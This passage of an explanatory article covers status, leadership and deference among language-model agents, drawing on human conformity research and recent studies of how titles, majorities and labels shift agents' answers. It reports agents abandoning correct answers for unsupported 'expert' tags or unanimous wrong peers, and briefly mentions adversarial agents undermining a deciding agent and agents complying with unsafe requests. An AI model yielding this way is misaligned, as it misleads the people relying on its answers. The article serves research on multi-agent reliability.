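# Leadership, status and deference among language-model agents

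## What it means for one agent to lead or defer to another

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and produces words that plausibly come next. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a task, a memory of the conversation so far and often tools such as a code editor, so that it can act and send messages instead of answering once and stopping. Developers increasingly put several agents on one job, using either copies of one model or models of different makers and sizes. When the agents disagree, the group has to settle on an answer. Research on leadership, status and deference among agents is about which answer the group adopts and why. The practical worry is that a group may follow the agent that asserts itself most effectively, even when that agent is wrong.

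### How one agent's message reaches another

Agents affect one another through text. Each time a model runs, it responds to the text in its context window (instructions, the task, its own earlier output, results from tools). A message from another agent is added to that text. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) express the model's output as a function, f(C, O), where C is the context the agent has about the task and O is what the other agent has produced. Influence is the difference O makes to the output.

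Ordinary software usually carries information between agents. In one team design in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), a small program appends the latest test results to every agent's context at the start of each round. A lead agent then runs and broadcasts directions, after which its teammates all run at the same time.

An agent can read an instruction without being bound by it. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives each instruction from the company, a developer or a user a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. These levels determine whose instruction a model should follow when a developer and a user want different things, but not which of two fellow agents has the better answer to a chemistry question.

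### Three settings

The simplest setting is a pair of agents that exchange answers. Both do the same task alone, then one or both see the other's answer and may revise their own. The information they exchange matters a good deal. Laustsen and colleagues have agents assign one of two labels to short texts, and show each agent its partner's label together with an explanation. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, has agents rate a movie review from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive), tells each agent about its partner's credentials and then shows it the partner's rating. Barkett's agents see no reasons for the rating, so only the rating itself and the credentials can influence them.

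In a multi-agent debate, agents exchange and revise answers over several rounds before a final answer, usually decided by majority vote. In some debates, every agent first answers alone. Others are sequential from the start. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) run three agents through four rounds in a fixed order, and each agent reads everything that came before its turn. Only the first contribution in such a debate is independent, because even the second agent reads the first one's answer before giving its own.

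A shared workspace is a forum, chat or set of files that several agents can read and write while they work. The agents may have no single question to answer and may never vote. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each agent has its own context and its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and any agent can post and read notes on a forum at any time during a twelve-hour task. The team is flat, meaning that no agent has a role or a manager, and its score is the best solution that any member submits. The usual alternative is to appoint an orchestrator, an agent that plans, assigns work and collects results.

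*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes four agents running on a Google model that played the game with a message channel and a shared memory, and decided for themselves how to split the work. Nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about a quirk in the software they used to craft items and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with the fix appears in 655 of the programs the agents wrote.

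### Status, influence, leadership and competence

Talk of a "leading" agent tends to run four things together. Status is how others regard an agent. Influence is whether its answer prevails. An agent leads if others carry out its instructions, and it is competent if it is right, or right often enough, when it works alone on the task in question. (The "stronger" of two models, here and later, is the one with the higher accuracy on that task, whatever its size or price.)

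The human concept of status needs some adapting for language-model agents. Barkett uses a sociological definition of status as the position that results from accumulated esteem, honor and respect. Most agents in experiments have accumulated none of these, since they start fresh with each trial, so a title, credential or model name in the prompt has to stand in for a reputation. These status cues are separate from anything the agent argues.

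In practice, the four do not always occur together. The Minecraft warning shows influence with hardly any leadership, since the other agents took up a fix without anyone having to give an order. The lead agent in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, by contrast, leads by appointment. Its prompt tells it to assign tasks and leave the files alone, and the workers' prompt tells them to do what the lead assigns. Their obedience therefore reveals little about whom they would follow if left to themselves. To find that out, one has to look for an emergent leader, an agent nobody appointed whose instructions others repeatedly carry out. A team may well do without one. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) borrows from research on human teams the idea that a leader adds value only by supplying some function the team lacks.

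Researchers also need to measure influence over an agent's answers separately from power over its actions, because an agent can comply with a request without changing its view. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) stage dialogues between high- and low-status characters, such as a principal and a teacher, and count successful persuasion separately from compliance with unsafe requests.

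A team could recognize its expert perfectly and still make poor use of that expertise. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) measure the two separately in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. They measure recognition by how much better a team does once it learns which member is the expert, and use by how far the informed team still falls short of the expert working alone.

### Two ways to measure who gives way

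An agent defers to another when it moves its answer or action toward the other's because of what the other said or who it appears to be. The reason for a shift is hard to observe, so researchers count how often agents shift toward another's answer or action.

The deference rate is the share of trials in which an agent shifts its first answer toward its partner's. Barkett counts any shift of more than 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. Here are five invented trials:

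| Trial | Agent's first rating | Partner's first rating | Agent's final rating | Deference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | yes |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.68 | yes |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 | no, unchanged |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | no, moved away |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes |

The agent defers in three trials of five, a rate of 60%. This rate gives trial 2, where the agent barely changes its rating, the same weight as trial 5, where it fully adopts its partner's. One agent's rate is also weak evidence of rank, because the partner may defer just as often. Barkett therefore subtracts one partner's rate from the other's. If the partner in this example deferred in one trial of five, the gap would be 40 percentage points, which would suggest a hierarchy. If the partner also deferred in three, there would be no gap and no hierarchy.

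Influence share is a measure suited to groups. It is the percentage of cases in which the group adopted a given side's answer, counting only cases where the two sides began with different answers and the group adopted one of them. Xu and colleagues use it for debates between one stronger agent and two copies of a weaker model. They use the answer each model gives when working alone as its starting answer, because an agent's first answer in a debate may already reflect what it has just read.

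Suppose such a group answers 20 questions. On nine of them, both sides would have given the same answer anyway, so the outcome doesn't show who prevailed. On two more, the group settles on an answer that neither side started from. Only the remaining nine count towards the influence shares. If the group adopts the stronger agent's answer on six of those and the weaker side's on three, the shares are 67% and 33%. In the debates that Xu and colleagues ran, about 45% of questions counted, the same proportion as here.

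These shares don't show who was right. Suppose the stronger agent had the correct answer on six of nine questions and the weaker side had it on the other three. A group that always picked the correct side would show a split of 67 to 33 and get all nine questions right. A group would show the same split but get only three right if it followed the stronger agent on three questions where that agent was right and three where it was wrong, and the weaker side on three where that side was wrong. Influence share also leaves out compromises that produce a new answer, since those cases aren't counted.

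Neither measure shows why an answer moved. A shift toward a partner may be a response to a good argument, which is what discussion is for. It may even have nothing to do with the partner, because models often change their answers when someone simply asks again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, pull these apart by putting the question to an agent a second time under three conditions, always starting from the same first answer:

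- The agent hears nothing about its peers. If it changes its answer here, the peers had no part in it.
- The agent sees the peers' bare answers. If it held firm when simply asked again and now adopts a peer's answer, no argument moved it. Hao and colleagues label this strict conformity.
- The agent sees answers and reasoning. If only this moves it to a peer's answer, then the reasoning made the difference, or at least the longer text did.

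Any of these changes can correct an error, create one, or swap one wrong answer for another, so the direction needs recording as well.

Laustsen and colleagues deal with the noise differently, by running each case ten times and comparing probabilities. If a model labels a text "positive" in two of ten runs when alone, and in nine of ten after reading a partner's argument for "positive", the probability has shifted by 0.7, before corrections for factors such as the model's general lean toward one label. They average these shifts to measure each model's persuasiveness (how far it moves others) and susceptibility (how far others move it).

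An agent can sensibly shift toward a partner's rating even when the partner gives no reasons for it. If two raters are equally good and their errors are independent, the average of their ratings will tend to be closer to the truth than either rating alone, so each should move toward the other. A high deference rate is a fault only when the agent gives way to a partner whose answer deserves less weight than its own.

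### What it costs to follow the wrong agent

Three agents face a yes-or-no question. One is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the group always follows the best agent, it is right 90% of the time. If it always follows one of the weaker agents, perhaps because that agent sounds confident, it is right 60% of the time.

A majority vote falls in between. The majority is right whenever at least two agents are, which can happen in four ways:

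| Who is right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.324 |
| The best agent and the first weaker one | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.216 |
| The best agent and the second weaker one | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.216 |
| Only the two weaker agents | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.036 |

No two of these can happen together, so we can add their probabilities, which gives 0.792. Over a thousand questions, the group would make about 100 errors if it follows the best agent, 208 if it votes and 400 if it follows the confident weaker one. Voting does worse than following the best agent because the two weaker agents outvote it when it is right (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144) four times as often as they outvote it when it is wrong (0.036).

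Condorcet's theorem of 1785, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), shows that majorities grow more reliable as groups grow, provided that voters err independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half. Three agents who are each right with probability 0.6, for instance, reach 0.648 by majority vote. The problem in the example is that the vote gives equal weight to agents of unequal accuracy. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) gives the standard remedy, which is to weight each vote by the log-odds of the voter's accuracy, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The best agent then gets a weight of 2.20 and the two weaker agents get 0.41 each, or 0.81 together, so the best agent's answer should win even when both others disagree with it.

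That result depends on how accurate the agents are. Two agents with an accuracy of 0.75 who agree would exactly balance one opposing agent at 0.9. If the two are at 0.8, a simple majority vote among the three reaches 0.928 and beats the best agent, so the best agent can do well to defer when the other two agree against it.

Independence matters just as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts or methods. Two agents running on the same model plausibly share much of this. If the two weaker agents always gave the same answer, they would win every vote, and the group's accuracy would drop from 0.792 to 0.6. Deference can cause the same drop even without a shared background, if one weaker agent always copies the other. If both copied the best agent instead, the group's accuracy would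 be 0.9.

### Four views of whom agents follow

Researchers hold four broad views about whom agents follow. The first is that agents defer to whoever has a title or claims authority, much as employees do. The second is that stronger models persuade weaker ones, whatever their labels. The third is that the agent who speaks first, or most firmly, gets its way. Pappu and colleagues represent the fourth view, that agents blend their opinions into a compromise without really ranking one another.

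These views differ on whether a leader emerges when nobody assigns one and, if so, on what grounds. They also differ on whether an agent that defers has been persuaded or has only changed its answer, and on whether a group notices when the agent it follows is wrong. For designers, the most useful question is whether they can make agents defer to more competent ones, and the right method depends on the other answers. If agents defer mainly because of titles, giving the title to the best agent might be enough, while a group that averages everyone's opinion would need a different way of combining answers.

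## What studies of human groups found about status and conformity

Many studies of deference among agents take their questions, and sometimes their whole design, from experiments on people. Since the middle of the twentieth century, sociologists and psychologists have studied why some members of a group prevail over others. They found that rank and a confident manner both increase a person's influence, and that a unanimous majority can get people to give answers they can see are wrong.

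### Status and expected ability

Torrance reported in 1954 that the pilots of B-26 bombers had more influence over their crew's decisions than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. Pilots kept this advantage when they were wrong, and even when the crew's task was to make up a story about an ambiguous picture. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1971), in *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction*, brought together about a dozen such studies of aircrews, juries and hospital wards. They proposed a general explanation that became known as expectation states theory.

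The explanation starts from a status characteristic, which is an attribute such as rank, education or sex that people value differently and use to infer other things about a person. When two people who differ on such a characteristic work on a shared task, influence develops in four steps:

1. The difference comes to mind, along with general assumptions about people of each kind (that officers are capable, say).
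2. Each person treats the difference as relevant to the task, unless they already believe that it isn't.
3. Each forms a performance expectation, a belief about how well the two of them will do, which favors the person of higher status.
4. These expectations shape behavior. The higher-status person gets more requests for an opinion, contributes more, receives more favorable reactions and gives way less often in a disagreement.

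The second step explains how an irrelevant characteristic can confer influence. Berger and colleagues call it the burden of proof, because people use a status difference unless they have a reason to set it aside. Someone who believes that academic standing has no bearing on athletic ability won't expect a professor to beat a student at basketball. On an unfamiliar task, people have no such belief, so the status difference affects their expectations. The fourth step can then hide a mistake made in the third, because a person whom nobody asks has few chances to show that the group underrated them.

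To test the theory, the researchers needed a task that nobody had prior beliefs about. They showed people large rectangles made up of smaller black and white ones and asked which color covered more area. The areas were so close that people chose white about half the time. Each participant sat behind a partition with a panel of buttons and lights, made a first choice, saw lights that supposedly showed their partner's choice, and then made a final choice. The experimenters controlled when the partner seemed to disagree and recorded how often each person stuck with the first answer.

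In the first of these experiments, Moore told 45 students at a junior college that their partner came from a nearby high school, and another 40 that theirs came from Stanford. Students who believed they had higher educational status than their partner were harder to influence. About half of each group also heard that students from the higher-status school did better at the task, but this did not significantly change the effect of status.

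A second experiment involved 180 Air Force staff sergeants, who thought their partner was either an airman third class or a captain. Some knew only the partner's rank. Others also heard how the partner had done on a general classification test, always in line with rank, and some of these heard that high scorers did better at the task. The table gives how often they kept their first answer:

| What the sergeant knew | Partner an airman | Partner a captain |
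|---|---|---|
| Rank only | 81% | 75% |
| Rank and test score | 82% | 74% |
| Rank, test score and its link to the task | 88% | 74% |

The gap is smallest where the sergeants knew only the rank. It is about one and a half times its standard error, calculated from the means and standard deviations that Berger and colleagues report, so chance could easily produce it. The second row is better evidence for the burden of proof. The gap there is about 2.7 standard errors, even though nobody had told these sergeants that either rank or test score was relevant to the task. The effect is still modest, since even sergeants who thought they were disagreeing with a captain kept their own answer about three times in four.

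Nobody doing the task could see which answer was right, so a sergeant who deferred to a captain wasn't ignoring clear evidence. The experiment shows only that status can sway people's judgment when they are unsure. This is a weaker claim than Torrance's claim that crews followed pilots who were wrong.

Later experiments complicated the theory. Seashore paired white women at a junior college with partners who supposedly differed from them in race, education or both, and found no differences in influence. Cohen, Kiker and Kruse suspected that the effect had been weakened because participants also learned what they had in common with their partners, such as age, and confirmed this in a follow-up. When two relevant cues pointed in opposite directions, people combined them. Those high on one ability and low on another gave way more than those high on both, and less than those low on both.

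Instructions can also weaken the effect of status. In Vanderbilt University's *Prompting people to listen to each other reduces inequality and improves group performance* (2018), researchers told some groups that their task needed a wide variety of skills and that no one person was likely to have them all. They told the control groups that some participants would be better at the task than others. The first instruction made groups more equal and more accurate.

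### Yielding to a majority

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Solomon Asch (1956) seated one male college student with a group of others, usually seven to nine, and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the others followed the experimenter's instructions and all named the same wrong line on 12 of the 18 trials. That line was off by at least three quarters of an inch. The student heard all but one of the others answer before his own turn.

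Across 123 students, 36.8% of answers on those 12 trials were wrong, compared with 0.7% when 37 other students judged the lines by themselves. The 123 students varied widely, with 29 never making an error and six making one every time. Most answers were still correct, and Asch concluded that the lines themselves had more effect on what people answered than the majority did.

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that people erred 3.6% of the time against a single opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Adding more opponents made little further difference, and the rate against 15 was 31.2%.

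Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect. With one ally who answered correctly, people made about a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group. Errors also fell, to 9%, when one member dissented by choosing a line that was further off than the majority's. People made more errors again once they lost their ally. If the ally joined the majority after six trials, people yielded about as often as those who had never had an ally. Errors rose less if the ally left for an appointment.

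Students in Asch's line experiment did not always believe the answers they gave. When Asch interviewed them afterwards, a very few of those who had named the wrong line seemed unaware that they had yielded to the group. Some had decided that the group must be right, even though the lines still looked different to them. Others knew that the group was wrong but went along because they didn't want to stand out. Some students who reported what they saw had become convinced that the majority was right, but thought the experiment required them to report what they saw anyway.

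To see how much the public setting mattered, Asch had 14 students arrive "late" and write down their answers while the others went on speaking aloud. Errors dropped to 12.5%. On the trials where the majority was furthest off, none of these students chose the majority's line, and those who erred picked one closer to the correct answer. The 12.5% doesn't reliably measure how much yielding reflects real persuasion, because the sample was tiny and the answers weren't fully private. All but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's.

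Deutsch and Gerard gave the two kinds of pressure their usual names in 1955. Under informational influence, a person takes other people's answers as evidence about what is true. Under normative influence, a person conforms to what others expect, for instance to avoid ridicule. Deutsch and Gerard predicted that normative influence would weaken when answers were anonymous. They saw no reason for informational influence to depend on belonging to a group, as long as the other people were motivated and able to report correct judgments.

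Later researchers have largely reproduced Asch's effect but disagree about its size and whom it applies to. FORRT's *Conformity*, a teaching resource from an open-science organization, cites several of these studies. Bond and Smith (1996) pooled many such experiments and found that conformity varied between countries and had declined in the United States since the 1950s. Franzen and Mader (2023) found an error rate of about a third, close to Asch's, and paying people for correct answers lowered the rate without eliminating it. Mori and Arai (2010) avoided using actors by giving one person in each group glasses that made the lines look different. Women conformed to the majority but men did not, which is hard to reconcile with Asch's results, since all his participants were men.

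### Influence gained by manner

People can also gain influence through how they behave once a discussion starts. Anderson and Kilduff published two studies of this in 2009. *Does Dominant Equal Competent* describes the first, in which 17 teams of four students had 45 minutes to design an environmental organization or a commercial website, with a $400 prize for the best team. Teammates rated members with dominant personalities highest on qualities such as general intelligence and self-discipline.

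Those ratings could have been accurate, so for the second study Anderson and Kilduff filmed groups solving math problems, where skill is easier to check. PsyBlog reports that they found a big gap between how competent the leaders were and how competent they seemed to others. Anderson says in Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest* that people in the top quarter for dominance gave answers 63% of the time and people in the bottom quarter 36%, although the two were equally competent. The groups also tended to settle on the first answer proposed, which favors members who offer answers readily.

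Speaking a lot seems to help in a similar way. According to the "babble hypothesis", how much a person says, regardless of quality, determines whether others see them as a leader. MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Babble Hypothesis*, found that speaking time still predicted who emerged as leader after they accounted for intelligence, personality and gender. Their participants were university students working together on a task, and men received on average one more vote than women, according to the World Economic Forum's *People who speak more are more likely to be considered leaders* (2021). But votes measure status, and a talkative member could be voted leader without persuading the group about what to do.

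Cause and effect are hard to separate here because, as Silicon Canals points out, a group can make someone talk more by directing questions to them. Berger and colleagues would expect this, since in their account people of higher status are asked for their opinion more often. MacLaren and colleagues used a statistical method meant to deal with this problem. But MacLaren told PsyPost (2021) that speaking time might be a proxy for other behavior, such as posture or changes in vocal pitch.

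*Signaling with babble*, by a team led by Loignon, found the same pattern in a different task, a simulated climb of Mount Everest by 38 teams with more than 190 members in total. On average, members who spoke more seemed more like leaders. According to a summary of the paper, listeners may also interpret the same amount of speech differently depending on the speaker's gender.

Anderson and colleagues argued in 2012 that overconfidence brings status because it looks like ability. People who sincerely overestimate themselves behave the way competent people do, and their peers have trouble telling the two apart.

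Anthropologists draw a related distinction between prestige and dominance. Henrich and Gil-White (2001) describe prestige as deference that people give freely to someone skilled, largely because staying close to that person lets them learn. Dominance is deference that someone extracts by force or threat. Cheng (2013) defines social rank as a person's degree of influence over matters such as group decisions, and wrote that it remained unclear exactly how people attain it. In small-scale societies, dominance is associated with rank in some groups but not in others.

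Anderson and Kilduff use "dominant" to describe an assertive personality, which can cause confusion because the assertive students they studied threatened nobody. These students gained influence because they looked skilled, so in Henrich and Gil-White's terms they received prestige that they hadn't earned. Groups that defer to prestige follow their competent members only if they can recognize competence.

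### Giving unequal partners equal weight

Even without a dominant member, a group can lose accuracy by weighting opinions equally when it averages them, just as it can by counting votes equally. Suppose two people estimate a quantity. Their errors are independent and average zero, but one person's typical error (the standard deviation) is 1 and the other's is 3. If they average their estimates, the typical error of the result is √(1² + 3²)/2, or about 1.58, so they would do better to use only the first person's estimate.

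The best way to combine two estimates is to weight each in inverse proportion to its squared typical error. If the two people's typical errors are 1 and 3, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the joint error is about 0.95, slightly lower than the better person's error of 1. Splitting the difference beats the better person only when the worse one's typical error is less than √3 (about 1.73) times as large, so equal weighting is a good rule for partners of similar ability.

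Bahrami and colleagues (2010) found a similar pattern in pairs who had to agree on when a faint visual target had appeared. Pairs of similar ability did better than their better member did alone, while pairs of very unequal ability did worse. Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) found that the less accurate partner gave too little weight to the other's opinion and the more accurate partner gave too much, so the two behaved as if they were closer in ability than they were.

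In a study by Granovskiy (2015), people answered questions and could then revise their guesses after seeing those of others. The less competent participants were not significantly more willing to change their answers, although they had the most to gain. Seeing other people's guesses still improved the group's performance a little.

A study led by Nakayama seems to conflict with these findings. ZME Science reports that people in the study's small groups were more likely to copy members who performed well, even when those members disagreed with the majority. Both sets of findings can be true, because a group may copy its best member more than anyone else and still copy that member less than it should.

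### What might carry over to language-model agents

Language models learn from human writing, in which people defer to captains and professors and go along with the crowd, so agents may well do some of the same. But that writing also often praises people who stood up to a mistaken majority, and developers train the models further after they have learned from it. Researchers therefore need to test whether any particular human finding holds for agents.

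Expectation states theory may be the best candidate for carrying over to language-model agents. The sergeants never saw their partners and communicated only through buttons and lights, so the effect doesn't require a body or a shared history. The experimenters told them only the partner's rank and, for most of them, how the partner's test score compared with their own. An agent that reads a line about its partner's credentials is in much the same position, and researchers have already adapted the experiment to language models. The burden of proof could work differently, though, because it depends on a person having no belief about whether a characteristic is relevant, and a model may have picked up many such beliefs that the sergeants lacked.

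Findings about prestige and reputation are harder to apply to language-model agents. People earn prestige over time as others watch them succeed, and agents that start fresh with each trial have no such record. Agents that keep a shared memory over a long project could in principle build one. Findings about speaking time are hard to apply for a different reason. Text doesn't carry posture or vocal pitch, and agents that run at the same time don't have to compete for a turn to speak. Their messages can still differ in length and number, but these differences may not affect a model as a long speech affects a listener.

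People may weight partners too equally out of politeness or to avoid blame for a bad decision, in which case agents may have no reason to do the same. But if people do it because they can't tell which of them is better, agents could easily have the same problem.

Asch's results divide in a similar way. Informational influence could carry over in full, because an agent can treat three matching answers as evidence just as a person can. Normative influence is more doubtful, because an agent may have no standing in the group to lose and nothing to fear from exclusion. Asch suggested an experiment in which the majority would be absent and the participant would only learn how others had answered, which is how an agent ordinarily encounters a majority. If agents conform only because they take other answers as evidence, they should conform about as often in private as when they reply to the group.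 Agents that conform less in private may be imitating people who had something to lose.

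## The view that agents defer to titles and claimed authority

The case for this view starts with the deference in the human writing that models learn from. To predict how a trainee answers a consultant, or how an employee answers a boss, a model has to learn who usually defers to whom. If it then plays the trainee in a conversation with a "team leader", the most likely continuation is that the trainee comes to agree with the leader. Later training may strengthen this tendency. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, suggest that rewarding models for cooperative behavior may also teach them to defer to any source that a prompt presents as expert.

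Designers of multi-agent systems often give agents titles. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists software-writing teams with a chief technology officer and a product manager, and research teams with a postdoc and a PhD student. The titles are meant to divide up the work. If this view is right, they also help to settle arguments, and agents should give the same message more weight when it comes from an agent with a higher title.

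### Barkett's experiment

The movie-review task that Barkett designed for a master's thesis at Columbia University adapts the experiment with the Air Force sergeants. Each trial has four steps:

1. Both agents rate the same review independently.
2. Each agent learns that it has a partner. In most conditions it also learns the partner's credentials, and that the partner will see its own.
3. Each agent sees both ratings.
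4. Each agent gives a final rating, after a reminder that taking a partner's judgment into account is legitimate and that only accuracy matters.

Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Others put GPT-4.1-nano together with the older GPT-3.5-turbo, which Barkett treats as the less capable model. In some conditions one agent was a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". In others they had equal standing or no stated status. Barkett ran about 500 trials of each kind and recorded these deference rates:

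| GPT-4.1-nano as | Partner | GPT-4.1-nano defers | Partner defers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | GPT-4.1-nano, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% | 35.1 |
| Equal | GPT-4.1-nano, equal | 42.5% | 44.1% | 1.6 |
| Senior | GPT-3.5-turbo, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% | 40.5 |
| Junior | GPT-3.5-turbo, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% | −3.0 |
| Equal | GPT-3.5-turbo, equal | 75.7% | 77.9% | 2.2 |
| No status given | GPT-3.5-turbo, no status given | 75.8% | 75.4% | −0.4 |

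The first two rows are the best evidence for the view. Two copies of one model read the same review, so only the wording of their prompts can explain the 35-point gap in deference. The senior deferred 18 points less than when the two had equal standing, and the junior deferred 15 points more.

### Does capability override titles?

Barkett concludes from the mixed pairs that differences in capability affect deference more than status does. The main evidence is that GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 77.9% of trials when status was equal, whereas GPT-4.1-nano deferred to its own copy in only 44.1%. But this comparison changes both the deferring agent and its partner, so GPT-3.5-turbo might defer that often to any partner.

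At equal standing, GPT-4.1-nano deferred to the older GPT-3.5-turbo in 75.7% of trials, almost as often as GPT-3.5-turbo deferred to it and far more often than it deferred to a copy of itself. This fits poorly with the claim, because GPT-4.1-nano should have held firm if capability decided which model deferred.

Part of the reason may be how Barkett counts deference. An agent can shift toward its partner only if the two disagree, and two copies of one model will often give the same or nearly the same rating. Those trials would lower the deference rates for identical pairs, which makes them hard to compare with the rates for mixed pairs.

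Barkett suggests that the models have some implicit sense of their relative capability, but it's hard to see where they would get it. The introductions gave credentials but not model names, and each agent saw only one number from its partner's work. Barkett also ranked the models by general specifications, such as how much text they can take in, so it isn't clear that GPT-4.1-nano is the better judge of movie reviews.

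A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5-turbo doesn't respond to titles. Its deference rate stayed between 74% and 78% in all four conditions, whereas the senior title halved GPT-4.1-nano's rate in the mixed pairs. On this explanation, no hierarchy appeared when Barkett gave GPT-3.5-turbo the senior title because titles don't affect that model. A pair of GPT-3.5-turbo agents, one senior and one junior, would test this, but the thesis has no such pair. If those agents showed no gap either, capability would not be needed to explain the result.

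Both models are also small and old by current standards, and Barkett limited their answers to a number, so they could not reason before deciding. There is no clear right answer to whether a review deserves 0.6 or 0.7, so an agent has little reason to resist a partner's rating. The results show that titles can create a hierarchy between agents, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens when a capable model has good grounds for its answer.

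### The same answer under different descriptions

Other researchers keep an answer fixed and change only the description of whoever gave it. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini multiple-choice questions and then told it one other agent's answer, which was always the option GPT-4o-mini had rated second most likely. They described that agent in one added phrase or sentence and counted how often GPT-4o-mini changed its answer.

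| Description of the other agent | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 51% |
| High school diploma | 46% |
| Employer | 54% |
| Employee | 52% |
| Expert in the question's field | 55% |
| Expert in another field | 48% |

These differences are small. The other agent's answer mattered more than its identity. When the other agent had no description, the model changed its answer 48% of the time if that agent gave the model's second choice and 29% of the time if it gave the option the model thought least likely. On two sets of opinion questions, an employer even swayed the model slightly less than an employee did.

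One large effect is hard to see in the averages, though, because the comparison between experts covers two sets of questions and one is about 60 times larger than the other. In the smaller set, 198 very hard science questions, the model changed its answer 72% of the time for an expert in the right field and 46% of the time for an expert in the wrong one. A credential may matter more when a question is too hard for the model.

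Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested how titles affect accuracy. They had four small open-weight models answer a question alone, then showed them bare answers from six invented peers. Three peers gave the right answer and three gave different wrong ones. With no titles, the models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time. When one peer had a tag such as "team leader" or "research director", this rose to 20.6%. The tag also made the models slightly less likely to correct a wrong answer. These effects were modest compared with that of agreement among peers. When all six untitled peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned a correct one 62.9% of the time.

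In a second test, Qu and colleagues set titled peers against untitled ones. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, the models switched to the titled peers' answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. But each added titled peer also replaced an untitled one on the other side, so much of the increase may be due to the number of peers supporting each answer. Keeping three peers on each side and moving only the titles would separate the effect of titles from the effect of numbers.

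The largest effects of a label come from Bajaj and Tiganj. They gave four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, yes-or-no questions along with a sentence saying how others had answered. The sentence attributed the same unanimous answer to friends, to experts or to other language models. It was right half the time, at random, and nothing in the prompt told the models to defer. The table shows how often they gave the wrong answer when nine sources had all given it:

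| Task | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong even with no outside answers, so some of these errors were not due to influence. Nine other language models added only a few percentage points to that error rate, while nine experts more than tripled it.

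Friends had about as much influence as other language models, so being human did not by itself give a source more influence. Bajaj and Tiganj confirmed this by setting one person against one language model. The models being tested seldom changed their answers, but on the reading questions 91% of the changes went toward the person if the prompt called them an expert, and 40% if it called them a friend. No condition attributed an answer to an expert agent, so it is still unknown whether an agent would gain as much from the label as a person does.

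It is reasonable to give experts extra weight, and the models had no information showing that these experts were right only half the time. The weakness is that an unsupported phrase in the prompt was enough to make the models give that weight.

A peer's model name could also work as a credential. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that a deciding agent did worse when its three adversaries ran on more capable models, and attributes this to the adversaries' perceived expertise. But the more capable models may simply have argued better. Sending the deciding agent identical messages under different model names would test the effect of the name alone.

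### How a title affects its holder

A title can also affect the agent that holds it. Choi and colleagues had two agents discuss over 12 turns which of two pieces of writing was better. The first speaker was called "General Public", and the second had one of nine titles, such as Judge, Leader or Expert. Both agents ran on either GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1. At several points the researchers asked the agents to score the two pieces, and kept these scores out of the conversation.

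A title might change what an agent says, so in a second experiment Choi and colleagues took conversations between two General Public agents and gave the second speaker a title without changing what either had said. On one set of examples, two untitled GPT-4o agents preferred the same piece 91% of the time after their first turns. When the second agent had a title, they agreed less than 75% of the time, whatever the title. Choi and colleagues conclude that authority works mainly because titled agents keep to their own view while the untitled agent is flexible. This matches what happened to Barkett's GPT-4.1-nano when it became the senior expert.

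The evidence that the untitled agent defers because of the title is weaker. By the fourth turn, the first GPT-4o agent agreed with an untitled partner's initial choice 98.8% of the time, but with a titled partner's less than 80% of the time. DeepSeek R1 agents came to agree in nearly every case, with or without titles. The GPT-4o results are also hard to interpret because titled agents often scored the two pieces equally, and their partners did not follow them in those cases.

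Choi and colleagues also compared three kinds of authority in their first experiment. On one set of examples, GPT-4o's agreement with holders of titles based on formal position (Judge, Foreman, Management) rose by an average of 2.8 points between the first and fourth turns. It rose by 7.2 points for titles that suggest specialized knowledge and by 7.5 for titles that suggest personal respect, such as Mentor. This suggests that agents respond more to apparent expertise than to formal position, although one of the "knowledge" titles, Attorney, has little to do with judging prose and still produced a larger rise than Expert did.

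### Rank compared with credibility

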